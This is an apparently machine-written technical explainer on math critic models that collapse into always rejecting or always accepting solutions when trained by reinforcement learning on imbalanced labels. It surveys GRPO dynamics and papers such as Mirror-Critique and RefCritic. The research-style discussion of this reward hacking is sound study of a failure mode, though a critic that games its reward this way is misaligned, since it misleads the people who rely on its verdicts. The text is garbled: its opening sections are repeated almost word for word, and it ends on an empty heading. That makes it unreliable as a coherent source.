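# Always-reject and always-accept collapse in math critics trained on imbalanced labels

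## How a critic can score well by giving one verdict

A math critic is a language model that reads a solution to a mathematics problem, writes an assessment of it and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Many researchers call it a verifier or a judge. Developers use critics to choose among candidate answers, to decide when a system should decline to answer, and to supply the reward when training other models.

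If most solutions in the training data carry the same label, a critic can get most of the reward by giving that verdict nearly every time, regardless of the solution. This is called an always-reject collapse when the critic calls nearly every solution incorrect, and an always-accept collapse when it calls nearly every solution, or every step of a solution, correct. Researchers reported cases of both in 2025 and 2026, in models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to much larger critics.

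### The solver, the checker and the critic

To produce the training data, a language model called the solver writes solutions to problems with known final answers. The solver is often the same model as the critic or an earlier version of it. A checker, usually a rule-based program, extracts the final answer from each solution and labels the solution correct if that answer matches the reference answer and incorrect if it doesn't. The critic gets the problem and the solution but not this outcome-verified label. It earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

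*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement, with a problem, a solution and a binary label in every training item. The matching rule can be very crude. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has the critic put True or False in a box at the end of its analysis, then extracts the verdict with a text-matching pattern and compares it with the label. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching verdict a reward of 0.7 instead of 1, which rescales the reward without changing which of two critics scores higher.

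The ratio of correct to incorrect solutions in the critic's training data depends on how good the solver is at the problems. Chen and colleagues note that most solutions are often labeled incorrect early in training and correct later on. An imbalance can therefore appear without anyone choosing it, and removing it takes a deliberate step. Chen and colleagues fill every batch with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

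Outcome-verified labels are easy to produce, but some are wrong, partly because checkers parse answers incorrectly. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that lost the exponent in answers such as a². Even Math-Verify, the checker that Yang, Guo and colleagues used, can fail on unusual formatting or problems with several answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source reinforcement-learning system, avoids much of this by rewriting problems so that every answer is an integer. Both Chen and colleagues and Yang, Wang and colleagues train on the resulting set of about 17,000 problems.

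Clean parsing doesn't help when the answer is right but the reasoning is bad. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. Such a solution is labeled "correct", so a critic that spots the flaw and rejects it gets no reward.

### The reward ignores the written critique

A critique may include a page of step-by-step analysis, but the reward depends only on the final verdict because, as Yang, Wang and colleagues explain, the intermediate steps are hard to verify. They say this matters more for critics than for solvers, since a solver rarely reaches the right answer through flawed steps, while a critic choosing between two verdicts can be right half the time by guessing at random.

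Some evidence suggests that roughly one in five critiques with the right verdict have faulty content. Yang, Guo and colleagues generated critiques with a 7-billion-parameter model and kept only those whose verdict matched the label. People then checked samples of 30 and approved 80% of the critiques in one set and 77% in another. The samples are tiny. The model was also given the reference solution, and I would expect critiques written without it to be worse.

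## How a critic can score well by giving one verdict

A math critic is a language model that reads a solution to a mathematics problem, writes an assessment of it, and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Many papers call it a verifier or a judge. Developers use critics to choose among candidate answers, decide when a system should decline to answer, and supply the reward for training other models.

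If most solutions in the training data carry the same label, a critic can get most of the reward by giving that label nearly every time, whatever the solution. This is an always-reject collapse when the critic calls nearly every solution incorrect, and an always-accept collapse when it calls nearly every solution, or every step of a solution, correct. Researchers reported both kinds in 2025 and 2026, in models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to much larger critics.

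### The solver, the checker and the critic

To create the training data, a language model called the solver writes solutions to problems with known final answers. The solver is often the same model as the critic, or an earlier version of it. A checker, usually a rule-based program, extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the reference answer. The solution's outcome-verified label is "correct" if the two answers match and "incorrect" if they don't. The critic gets the problem and the solution but not the label. It earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

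Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used this arrangement, with a problem, a solution and a binary label in every training item. The matching rule can be very crude. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, had the critic end its analysis with a boxed True or False, then extracted the verdict with a text-matching pattern and compared it with the label. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, gave a matching verdict a reward of 0.7 instead of 1, which rescales the reward without changing which of two critics scores higher.

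The label ratio, meaning the shares of correct and incorrect items in the critic's training data, depends on how good the solver is at the problems. Chen and colleagues note that the labels are often mostly "incorrect" early in training and mostly "correct" later. An imbalance can therefore appear without anyone choosing it, but removing it takes a deliberate step. Chen and colleagues do this by filling every batch with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

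Outcome-verified labels are easy to produce, but some are wrong, partly because checkers misread answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that lost the exponent when it parsed an answer like a². Even Math-Verify, the checker that Yang, Guo and colleagues used, can make mistakes on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source reinforcement-learning system, avoids many of these errors by rewriting problems so that every answer is an integer. Both Chen and colleagues and Yang, Wang and colleagues train on the resulting set of about 17,000 problems.

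Parsing the answer cleanly doesn't help when the answer is right but the reasoning is bad. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. Such a solution is labeled "correct", so a critic that spots the flaw and rejects the solution gets no reward.

### The reward ignores the written critique

A critique may run to a page of step-by-step analysis, but the reward depends only on the final verdict because, as Yang, Wang and colleagues explain, the intermediate steps are hard to verify. They add that this matters more for critics than for solvers, since a solver rarely reaches the right final answer after making errors along the way, while a critic chooses between two verdicts and can be right half the time by guessing.

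In two very small samples, roughly one in five critiques with the right verdict had faulty content. Yang, Guo and colleagues generated critiques with a 7-billion-parameter model and kept only those whose verdict matched the label. People then checked samples of 30 and approved 80% of the critiques in one set and 77% in another. The model had the reference solution when it wrote these critiques, and critiques written without it are probably worse.

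Shao and colleagues had the same problem with a critic that grades proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. It could earn full reward by predicting the right grade while inventing errors. They trained another model to check whether the reported errors existed, and made its score part of the reward. That model's average rating of critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted grades stayed the same. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced proofs, describes a similar reward, in which a large model reads each critique and gives 0 for a verdict in the wrong direction, and 0.5, 0.75 or 1 otherwise, depending on the quality of the match. Both schemes need a second model to read the critiques. A rule that only matches verdicts gives a careful critique and a careless one the same reward if they reach the same verdict.

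### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Chen and colleagues and both Yang teams train their critics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each item (a problem with a solution), the trainer samples several critiques from the current critic. Chen and colleagues sample 8, and Yang, Guo and colleagues sample 16. The trainer gives each critique a reward, then computes its advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and, in the standard form, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

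Suppose the solution is incorrect, and six of eight critiques reject it. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The six rejecting critiques each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the two accepting critiques each get about −1.73. The update moves the critic toward rejecting this solution.

Now suppose all eight critiques reject it. Every reward is 1, so every advantage is 0 and the item contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight wrongly accept it. Every reward is 0, which equals the average, so the critic learns nothing from its mistakes. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the general formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G outputs get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the size of the update scales with √(k(G − k))/G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It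 peaks at 0.5 for an even split, falls to 0.33 for seven against one, and is zero for a unanimous group.

Two common variants change this step. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation weights questions by their difficulty. It leaves the division out, and Yang, Guo and colleagues follow it. Without the division, the advantages in the example above become +0.25 and −0.75. *DAPO* keeps the division but discards unanimous groups and samples new ones until the batch is full. Neither variant accounts for which verdict is more common, so neither corrects an imbalanced label ratio.

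When GRPO trains a critic, the rewarded answer is always one of two words, whereas a solver's rewarded answer differs from problem to problem. Every group of mixed verdicts on an incorrect solution pushes the critic toward "incorrect", and every such group on a correct solution pushes it toward "correct". If three quarters of the solutions are incorrect and the critic can't yet tell them apart, the pushes toward "incorrect" outnumber the others three to one. The updates also reinforce whatever reasoning led to the rewarded verdicts, so the critic may learn to discriminate as well, but favoring one word is plausibly easier to learn.

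Once the critic favors one verdict strongly enough, the learning signal fades. Bay and Yearick give the chance of a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single output earns the reward and G is the group size. If a critic rejects with probability 0.95 regardless of the solution, about 66% of its groups of 8 are unanimous; at a probability of 0.99, about 92% are. Larger groups help somewhat. With groups of 16, the figures fall to 44% and 85%. A critic that always rejects gets no correction from the reward, even on correct solutions, which it always misjudges. In some set-ups, a penalty for drifting from the starting model could still pull the critic back, but Yang, Guo and colleagues removed that penalty.

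### Accuracy, and what it hides

A proper description of a critic gives its error rates on correct and incorrect solutions separately. Let s be the share of correct solutions in the data, and let "correct" be the positive class.

- Recall on correct solutions (P1) is the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts.
- Recall on incorrect solutions (P2) is the share of incorrect solutions that the critic rejects. Some papers call it the true negative rate.
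- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label: s·P1 + (1 − s)·P2.
- Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two recalls: (P1 + P2)/2.
- Precision of acceptance is the share of accepted solutions that are in fact correct: s·P1 / (s·P1 + (1 − s)(1 − P2)).

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) explains that switching which class counts as positive only swaps the two recalls but turns precision into a different quantity.

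With a reward of 1 or 0, the critic's average reward in training is its accuracy on the training data. That is where the trouble comes from. Take 1,000 solutions, of which 750 are incorrect and 250 are correct, and compare three critics:

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted (of 250) | Incorrect solutions rejected (of 750) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
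| Rejects everything | 0 | 750 | 75% | 50% | undefined |
| Right on 70% of each kind | 175 | 525 | 70% | 70% | 43.75% |
| Accepts everything | 250 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The critic that rejects everything earns 750 points of reward, while the one that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones earns 700. In general, if a fraction s of the solutions are correct, rejecting everything scores 1 − s and accepting everything scores s. When 90% of solutions are incorrect, a critic that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect solutions must be right more than 90% of the time to beat one that always answers "incorrect". The same threshold applies when 90% are correct, but the constant verdict to beat is then "correct". At an even split, a constant verdict scores 50%, so any ability to discriminate beats it.

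Rejecting everything scores higher than a given critic whenever the critic's acceptance precision is below 50%, meaning that fewer than half of the solutions it accepts are correct. The 70% critic accepts 400 solutions, 175 of them correct and 225 incorrect. If it rejected all 400 instead, it would lose 175 points and gain 225, which accounts for the 50-point gap. Similarly, accepting everything scores higher than a given critic whenever fewer than half of the critic's rejections are right.

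A perfect critic would earn all 1,000 points under this reward, more than any constant verdict, but small critics often earn less than a constant verdict would. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested critics on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so accuracy and balanced accuracy were the same. Critics with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on critiques alone and with balanced data, averaged 57.0%, 63.4% and 73.8% across five benchmarks. If each critic's recall was about equal on correct and incorrect solutions, all three would score lower than a constant "incorrect" on the 1,000 solutions above, though the largest only barely. An untrained critic would presumably score lower still.

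The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that look for safety violations in a set of responses, 8.3% of which are violations. The judges score 85% and 90% accuracy, but a judge that never reported a violation would have scored 91.7%.

A constant verdict carries no information about the solution, so a critic that gives one is less useful than its accuracy suggests. Yang, Guo and colleagues, for instance, weight each candidate answer by the share of critiques that accept it, plus a small constant, and abstain when the average share for the winning answer falls below 20%. With an always-reject critic, every candidate would get the same weight, so the vote would reduce to a plain majority vote, and the system would abstain on every question. If a constant critic supplied the reward for training a solver, it would give every solution the same reward,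 and under GRPO the solver would learn nothing.

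## Choosing the label ratio in advance: Critic-CoT, SCRIT, RefCritic and SCI-Verifier

A critic that always gives the same verdict scores only 50% when the labels are evenly split, so a simple precaution is to set the label ratio before training. Critic builders were already doing this in 2024, at first for critics trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which the critic learns to reproduce finished critiques word by word, with no reward for the verdict. The first two critics below, Critic-CoT and SCRIT, were trained this way. They have 70 and 72 billion parameters, far more than the small models in which researchers reported collapse, so size may account for some of the differences.

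### Critic-CoT and its two lopsided sources

*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on critiques that check a solution step by step. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the first batch. A critique of an incorrect solution entered the training data only if it flagged a step and a rewrite from that step onward reached the reference answer. A critique of a correct solution had to flag no steps.

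Critic-CoT trained separate critics for two sets of problems, and the first-stage data contained mostly correct solutions for one set and mostly incorrect solutions for the other. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote ten solutions to each question. The team chose this weaker solver because GPT-4 already got 92% of the test questions right and would have supplied few errors. Even so, 78% of the resulting critiques (49,832) were of correct solutions and 22% (13,653) were of incorrect ones. For MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the team took 90,074 GPT-4 solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled each step. Only 13% of these solutions (11,665) had no incorrect step, while 87% (78,409) had one.

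Competition problems are harder than grade-school ones, which explains part of the reversal but probably not all of it, since an early GPT-4 solved 52.6% of a 500-problem MATH sample. The PRM800K solutions also had to be right at every step to count as correct, which is stricter than matching the final answer, and the solutions chosen for labeling may not be a random sample.

The MATH skew got worse after GPT-4-Turbo wrote its critiques, with 69,775 incorrect solutions remaining and only 1,606 correct ones, or 98% to 2%. Zheng, Lou and colleagues don't explain why so few correct solutions remained.

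In the second stage, the newly trained critic wrote its own solutions, and the team kept at most five correct and five incorrect ones per question. That brought the share of correct solutions to 59% on GSM8K (calculated from the totals, because one printed count doesn't match them) and 44% on MATH. The GSM8K data stayed uneven because a strong model may not produce five wrong answers to an easy question even in 512 attempts. The team trained the final critics on the combined data from both stages.

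The team also trained critics on each stage alone and tested every critic on its own solutions. They reported precision and recall for detecting errors. Combined with each model's accuracy as a solver, these figures give an approximate recall on correct solutions:

| Training data | Share labeled correct | Recall on correct solutions | Recall on incorrect solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, stage one | 78% | 94% | 41.5% |
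| GSM8K, stage two | 59% | 96–97% | 25.0% |
| GSM8K, both stages | 69% | 95% | 58.2% |
| MATH, stage one | 2% | 40–55% | 93.7% |
| MATH, stage two | 44% | 91% | 45.8% |
| MATH, both stages | 28% | 72% | 73.7% |

The ranges mark rows where the reported figures don't quite agree with each other.

The critic trained on 98% incorrect solutions was strongly biased toward rejection, but it didn't collapse, since it still accepted roughly half of the correct solutions. When the model rewrote the solutions it had rejected, its accuracy on MATH fell from 53.2% to 41.2%, presumably because it replaced many right answers with wrong ones. The stage-one GSM8K critic was biased toward acceptance. Its verdicts were 89.3% accurate, slightly worse than the 90.7% it would have scored by accepting everything.

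The label ratio doesn't explain all the results in the table. The stage-two MATH critic was trained on nearly balanced data and still missed more than half of the incorrect solutions, while the critic trained on 28% correct data had the smallest gap between its recall on correct and incorrect solutions. The two stages also differ in which models wrote the solutions and critiques, so no comparison here isolates the effect of the ratio.

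### SCRIT's ratio experiment

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCRIT, a method that trains Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own critiques. Seven other models each write one solution to every problem, and a problem stays in the data only if at least one solution is correct and at least one is incorrect.

Without a reference solution, the 72-billion-parameter model that SCRIT uses to write critiques often approved flawed solutions, which the paper calls "rubber-stamping". A critic can therefore lean toward acceptance before it has seen any imbalanced labels. To counter this, SCRIT gives the model a different, correct solution to the same problem. The model studies it, checks the target solution step by step until it finds an error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected solution. The model then checks that correction, and SCRIT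 keeps the critique only if the correction passes. About half of the critiques passed (342,000 of 665,000). The final training set has 170,000 critiques, split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions, and omits the reference solutions so that the critic learns to work without them.

For the ratio experiment, the team trained on 10,000 examples each time and changed only the shares of correct and incorrect solutions:

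| Correct to incorrect | Critique-and-correct accuracy | Error-identification F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No critique training | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| 75:25 | 55.1 | 38.1 |
| 50:50 | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| 25:75 | 56.6 | 41.0 |

The first score measures how often the critic's corrected solution is right, averaged over deliberately incorrect solutions, a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones, and the original model's own solutions. The second score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, where it must also find the first wrong step. A critic that always gave the same verdict would get an F1 of zero, because one of the two accuracies would be zero.

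The critic trained on 75% incorrect solutions scored higher than the one trained on 75% correct solutions, by 1.5 points on the first score and 2.9 on the second. Tang, Li and colleagues suggest that incorrect solutions expose the critic to more kinds of mistakes and corrections, and force it to look for errors instead of confirming good steps. This fits their earlier observation that the model approved too many solutions. Such a model probably gains little from more examples of approval, and the F1 of the critic trained on 75% correct solutions was barely above that of the model with no critique training.

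The evidence that 25:75 beats an even split is much weaker. One score fell by 0.2 and the other rose by 0.8, changes about as large as those seen when the team switched the model that wrote the solutions. Both scores also combine results on correct and incorrect solutions, so the critic could still lean mildly toward rejection. Still, a majority of incorrect examples evidently doesn't have to harm a critic trained by imitation. Mirror-Critique, the reward-trained critic of Yang, Guo and colleagues, had the same 75% share but drifted toward answering False.

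### Why imitation tolerates skew better than a reward does

Suppose that 75% of the solutions are incorrect and that a critic can't tell them from the correct ones, so it rejects every solution with the same probability q. Imitation training minimizes the average of −log(probability of the right verdict), which here is −(0.75 log q + 0.25 log(1 − q)). This is lowest at q = 0.75, so the critic learns to reproduce the label ratio. Reward-driven training maximizes the expected reward, 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q, which rises until q = 1, so the critic learns to always give the more common verdict. Imitation training only partly protects against this collapse, because a user who always takes the critic's more likely verdict would get a rejection every time at q = 0.75 too.

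The verdict is also a tiny part of what the critic imitates. Most of the loss comes from the written analysis, which differs from one solution to the next, and once the analysis has named an error in step three, the verdict usually follows from it. A reward for the verdict alone doesn't show the critic what the analysis should contain. Imitating the analyses helps only if they are sound. In a manual check of Critic-CoT's training data, about 85% of the critiques of incorrect solutions identified the first error and the reason for it.

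A smaller critic shows the same tolerance of skewed labels. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate about 4,500 long critiques, which label 23,706 steps correct and 4,100 incorrect. At 85% "correct", these step labels are more skewed than the 70.2% in StepWiser, a reward-trained critic of single steps that came to accept too much. However, each critique stops at the first incorrect step, so 4,100 incorrect steps imply roughly 4,100 incorrect solutions, which means the data lean toward "incorrect" by nine to one when counted by solution.

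Imitating these critiques raised the model's average F1 from 34.1 to 54.1. To reach 54 on a test set, a critic needs at least 37% accuracy on both correct and incorrect solutions, so it can't give nearly the same verdict every time. Yang, Chen and colleagues then trained the model further with GRPO on human-labeled data, which raised the average to 67.1. Their critic must locate the first wrong step, so it can't get much reward by rejecting everything. If most solutions were correct, it could still get an easy reward by accepting every solution.

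*CoVerRL* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that, when a critic is rewarded for binary verdicts, balanced sampling amounts to an implicit form of preference optimization, in which the critic learns to favor one solution over another. For example, if the critic accepts a correct solution with probability a and an incorrect one with probability b, and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1, the expected reward for the pair is a + (1 − b). Lowering both probabilities by 0.1 leaves this total unchanged, so the critic gains only by widening the gap between them. With three incorrect solutions for each correct one, the total becomes a + 3(1 − b), and lowering both probabilities by 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.2, even though the critic is no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

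### Balanced recipes for reward-driven training

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a reward to train their critic because training it to imitate example critiques had worked poorly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques, and its verdict accuracy on solutions to AIME 2025, a competition exam, rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the solver revised its work using these critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The team attributes this to shallow reasoning and vague feedback in the critiques. The verdict accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because if the test solutions were the solver's ordinary output, about 85.6% of them were incorrect, and a critic that rejected everything would have scored higher.

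The team balances the labels within each problem. They start with about 120,000 problems, having removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in all or none of eight attempts. The solver then writes eight responses to each problem. The team again drops problems whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, discards unfinished responses, and keeps at most one correct and one incorrect response per problem. This is stricter than equalizing the totals. Pairing a correct and an incorrect response to the same problem prevents the critic from guessing the verdict from the problem alone, which it could do if it saw mostly incorrect solutions to hard problems and correct solutions to easy ones.

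In the last 300 of 900 training steps, correctly rejecting a solution earns a bonus equal to the fraction of eight revised solutions that reach the right answer. Accepting a correct solution never earns this bonus. On balanced data, if that fraction averages r, rejecting everything would earn an average of 0.5 + 0.5r, against 0.5 for accepting everything. Perfect verdicts would still earn the most, 1 + 0.5r at the same success rate, but equal label counts no longer give the two constant verdicts the same reward. Tang, Xiang and colleagues found that the bonus improved the solver's revisions, but they did not compare balanced with unbalanced data.

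In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters, about the size at which others reported collapse. Their critics have a task that is easier to define, which is to decide whether the answer in a response is equivalent to a given reference answer, for example when one is a factored form of the other. The critics train first by imitation and then with the DAPO method. For the DAPO phase, the team uses equal numbers of positive and negative examples so that the critic won't rely on the label ratio instead of reasoning.

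The two critics scored 85.4% and 86.3% on a balanced test set, so they didn't collapse. Whether they would have collapsed without the rebalancing is unknown, because the team's ablations (comparisons that change one part of the method) cover the training phases, the source of the data and the use of written reasoning, but not the label ratio.

*AdvancedMathBench* reports how a reward-trained proof critic with 35 billion parameters changed as its training data grew. Adding newly annotated proofs, most of them invalid, raised recall on invalid proofs to 79.8% but lowered recall on valid ones. Adding proofs known to be correct then brought recall on valid proofs back up to 81.4%. One would expect this if the label ratio shifts the critic's verdicts. But each step also added new material, and the test set has only 94 proofs, so a few verdicts could move either figure by several points.

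Data with equal label totals can also be imbalanced within each source. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a critic that reads a solution and a proposed error, then decides whether the error justifies rejecting the solution. Its GRPO training pool is nearly balanced, with 903 examples labeled "no" and 784 labeled "yes". But 774 of the 1,044 examples from the Putnam competition are "no", while 514 of the 643 from the other three sources are "yes". Answering "no" to everything would score 53.5%. A critic that could recognize Putnam problems by their style would score 76.3% by answering "no" to those and "yes" to the rest, without assessing any of the proposed errors. RefCritic's matched pairs would prevent this shortcut, because the same problem appears with both labels.

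## Mirror-Critique: three quarters incorrect labels and a critic that answers False

RefCritic and SCI-Verifier balanced their labels in advance and didn't report what happens without that step. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested both balanced and unbalanced labels in Mirror-Critique, whose critic drifted toward answering False.

Mirror-Critique builds both the solver and the critic from Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The critic is meant to help choose among 16 candidate solutions to a problem, especially when the right answer is in the minority and a majority vote would miss it.

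### Where the incorrect labels came from

The team first trained the solver by reinforcement learning on roughly 45,000 problems and saved its solutions throughout the run. They removed duplicates and gave each remaining solution to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with the problem and a reference solution. This model had to analyze the solution step by step without mentioning the reference, and the team kept only critiques whose verdict matched the label.

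One published example concerns the fewest games 16 football teams must play so that, among any three teams, two have played each other. The solution's answer is 65. The critique approves the early steps, then correctly states that the answer should be 120 − 64 = 56, but its first step describes the graph theory backwards.

Most of the critiques that survived the filter ended in False. Yang, Guo and colleagues don't explain why, but two features of their pipeline may explain it. Some solutions came from early in the solver's training, when it was presumably weaker. The removal of duplicates may matter more. The team used Math-Verify, which compares final answers, so they probably kept only one solution for each answer. All correct solutions to a problem share one answer, while incorrect ones can have many. Suppose a solver writes eight solutions to a problem, four of them correct and four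 with three different wrong answers between them. Keeping one solution per answer leaves one correct solution and three incorrect ones, so 75% of the remaining solutions are incorrect even though the solver was right half the time.

Before any reward-driven training, the team trained the base models to imitate these critiques, using 170,000 for the smaller model and 116,000 for the larger. This was necessary because the base models almost never produced a usable critique, and rewarding correct verdicts can't help a model that doesn't give any. Sometimes the models repeated the instructions or copied out the solution instead.

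### The collapse and the repair

Yang, Guo and colleagues report that, when trained on data in which about 75% of the solutions were incorrect, the critic "quickly adjusts the distribution of predictions" toward answering False for everything. They call this reward hacking and say that sampling correct and incorrect solutions at 1:1 solved the problem.

Mirror-Critique reports results for only one skewed ratio, so it's unclear whether training with 60% of solutions labeled incorrect would have caused the same collapse, a milder bias toward False, or no noticeable effect. It also doesn't report the number of training steps or the critic's separate recalls on correct and incorrect solutions.

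Mirror-Critique plots accuracy and F1 during training for the balanced run of the 7-billion-parameter critic and describes both as gradually rising. A critic that always gave the same verdict would have stayed at 50% accuracy, so this one was learning to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It could still favor one verdict, since a critic that accepts 60% of correct solutions and rejects 90% of incorrect ones has the same 75% accuracy as one that gets 75% of each kind right.

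*AdvancedMathBench* reports that rewarding a 35-billion-parameter proof critic for binary verdicts alone raised recall on invalid proofs from 51.6% to 67.3% but lowered recall on valid proofs from 76.1% to 65.5%. The combined F1 still improved by 4.9 points, so that score alone would hide the loss on valid proofs. Adding a reward for the quality of the written critique raised recall on invalid proofs further, to 72.1%, and left recall on valid proofs almost unchanged at 66.1%. Mirror-Critique's balanced critic may also have gained recall on one class while losing it on the other, and its training curves wouldn't show this.

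Besides balancing the data, Yang, Guo and colleagues filtered it for the reward-driven phase. They kept only question-solution pairs with an "accuracy rate" below 60%, so that the critic would pay more attention to correct answers that are in the minority. This rate is presumably the share of the solver's attempts at the question that were correct. Such a filter removes the easier questions and leaves a larger share of incorrect solutions, which increases the need for balancing. The final critics were trained with both the filter and 1:1 sampling, so their test results don't isolate the effect of either.

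It is also unclear whether the 1:1 ratio holds for each question, as it does in RefCritic's data, or only overall. For example, a solver might attempt two questions ten times each and get five right on one and one right on the other. Keeping all six correct solutions and a random six of the 14 incorrect ones would give an even split overall. But on average, 70% of the solutions kept for the easier question would be correct, and 79% of those kept for the harder question would be incorrect. A critic could then get about 74% accuracy by judging only the question's difficulty.

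*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes an even cruder shortcut than recognizing Putnam problems. The rule answers "incorrect" if a problem contains the word "triangle"; otherwise, it answers "correct" only if there is a run of three hyphens. It is highly accurate on a proof-checking dataset, partly because language models often get geometry proofs wrong. The paper's own data has equal numbers of generated solutions with correct and incorrect final answers for every problem.

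### Why the drift is fast and hard to reverse

The earlier comparison with imitation gives the direction of the drift for a critic that can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A fuller version of that simplified calculation, which is not in the Mirror-Critique paper, also accounts for the speed. If the critic accepts each solution with probability p and a share s of the solutions are correct, its expected reward is

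R = s·p + (1 − s)(1 − p).

Training doesn't change p directly. It changes the model's internal score for accepting relative to rejecting, called the logit, which equals log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of the reward with respect to the logit is

(2s − 1)·p·(1 − p).

The sign of the first factor determines whether the reward pushes the critic toward acceptance or rejection. At s = 0.25 the factor is −0.5, so the reward pushes the critic toward rejection whatever its current p. When s is above 0.5, the reward pushes toward acceptance, the direction StepWiser's critic took. At s = 0.5 the reward pushes in neither direction, and giving more weight to the rarer label can have the same effect.

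The second factor, p(1 − p), sets the speed. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the critic settles on one verdict. If the logit moves at a rate equal to the slope, the critic's path at s = 0.25 looks like this, with time in arbitrary units:

| Chance of accepting a solution | Slope | Time since 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.125 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.094 | 10 |
| 10% | −0.045 | 27 |
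| 1% | −0.005 | 216 |

The critic's acceptance rate falls from 50% to 10% in 27 units, then takes another 190 to reach 1%. The rate may have started nearer 25%, since imitation teaches a critic without skill to copy the label ratio. From there, it would reach 10% in 17 units. With a milder skew of 55% incorrect solutions, each stage takes five times as long as with 75%, so a short training run might end before anyone noticed a problem.

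This slope applies fairly directly to Mirror-Critique, because the team left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that removing both this division and GRPO's correction for response length gives an unbiased estimate of the ordinary reward gradient. The division gives extra weight to groups of nearly unanimous verdicts. For large groups, the slope then shrinks with the square root of p(1 − p), so at p = 1% it is about ten times as large as it is without the division. Standard GRPO would therefore push a critic closer to giving the same verdict every time before the signal faded. The resampling in *DAPO* would also sustain the drift, because three quarters of the mixed groups it collects would still come from incorrect solutions.

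The fading matters most if someone tries to repair a collapsed critic. Mei and Osband (2026) analyze the general effect in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Under ordinary policy-gradient training, an option's logit changes in proportion to the option's probability, so a good option that the model almost never picks becomes more likely only very slowly. In their example with three options, a model that started with a 1% chance of picking the best one needed over 7,000 iterations to escape. Their worst traps require a third option worse than the favored one, but the slowdown also affects a choice between two verdicts. If the labels in the example above flipped to 75% correct once the critic had reached 1%, returning to 50% would take 216 units, the same as the decline. If the labels became evenly split, nothing would push this critic in either direction, and it would stay at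 1%. Balancing the data before training is much safer than waiting for a collapse.

The calculation can also include skill, since real critics can usually tell correct solutions from incorrect ones to some degree. Let m be the critic's general leaning toward acceptance and d its skill, so that the logit of accepting is m + d for a correct solution and m − d for an incorrect one. Suppose d stays fixed and training changes only m. At 75% incorrect labels, a critic that starts out judging 60% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones rightly ends up rejecting everything, as a critic with no skill does. This happens to any critic that starts below 63.4%. A critic that starts at 70% stops partway, when it accepts 32% of correct solutions and 8% of incorrect ones. Its accuracy on the training data rises from 70% to 77%, while its balanced accuracy falls from 70% to 62%.

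The model assumes fixed skill, but in practice skill changes during training, so the outcome depends partly on whether the critic learns to discriminate before its bias toward one verdict takes over. The model also leaves out the written analysis. Still, it suggests that weaker critics collapse more readily than stronger ones at the same label ratio. In the model, an even split of labels removes the push toward one verdict and also pulls a lopsided critic with some skill back toward the middle. That pull is weak if the critic already gives nearly the same verdict every time.

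### What a constant False does to the final answers

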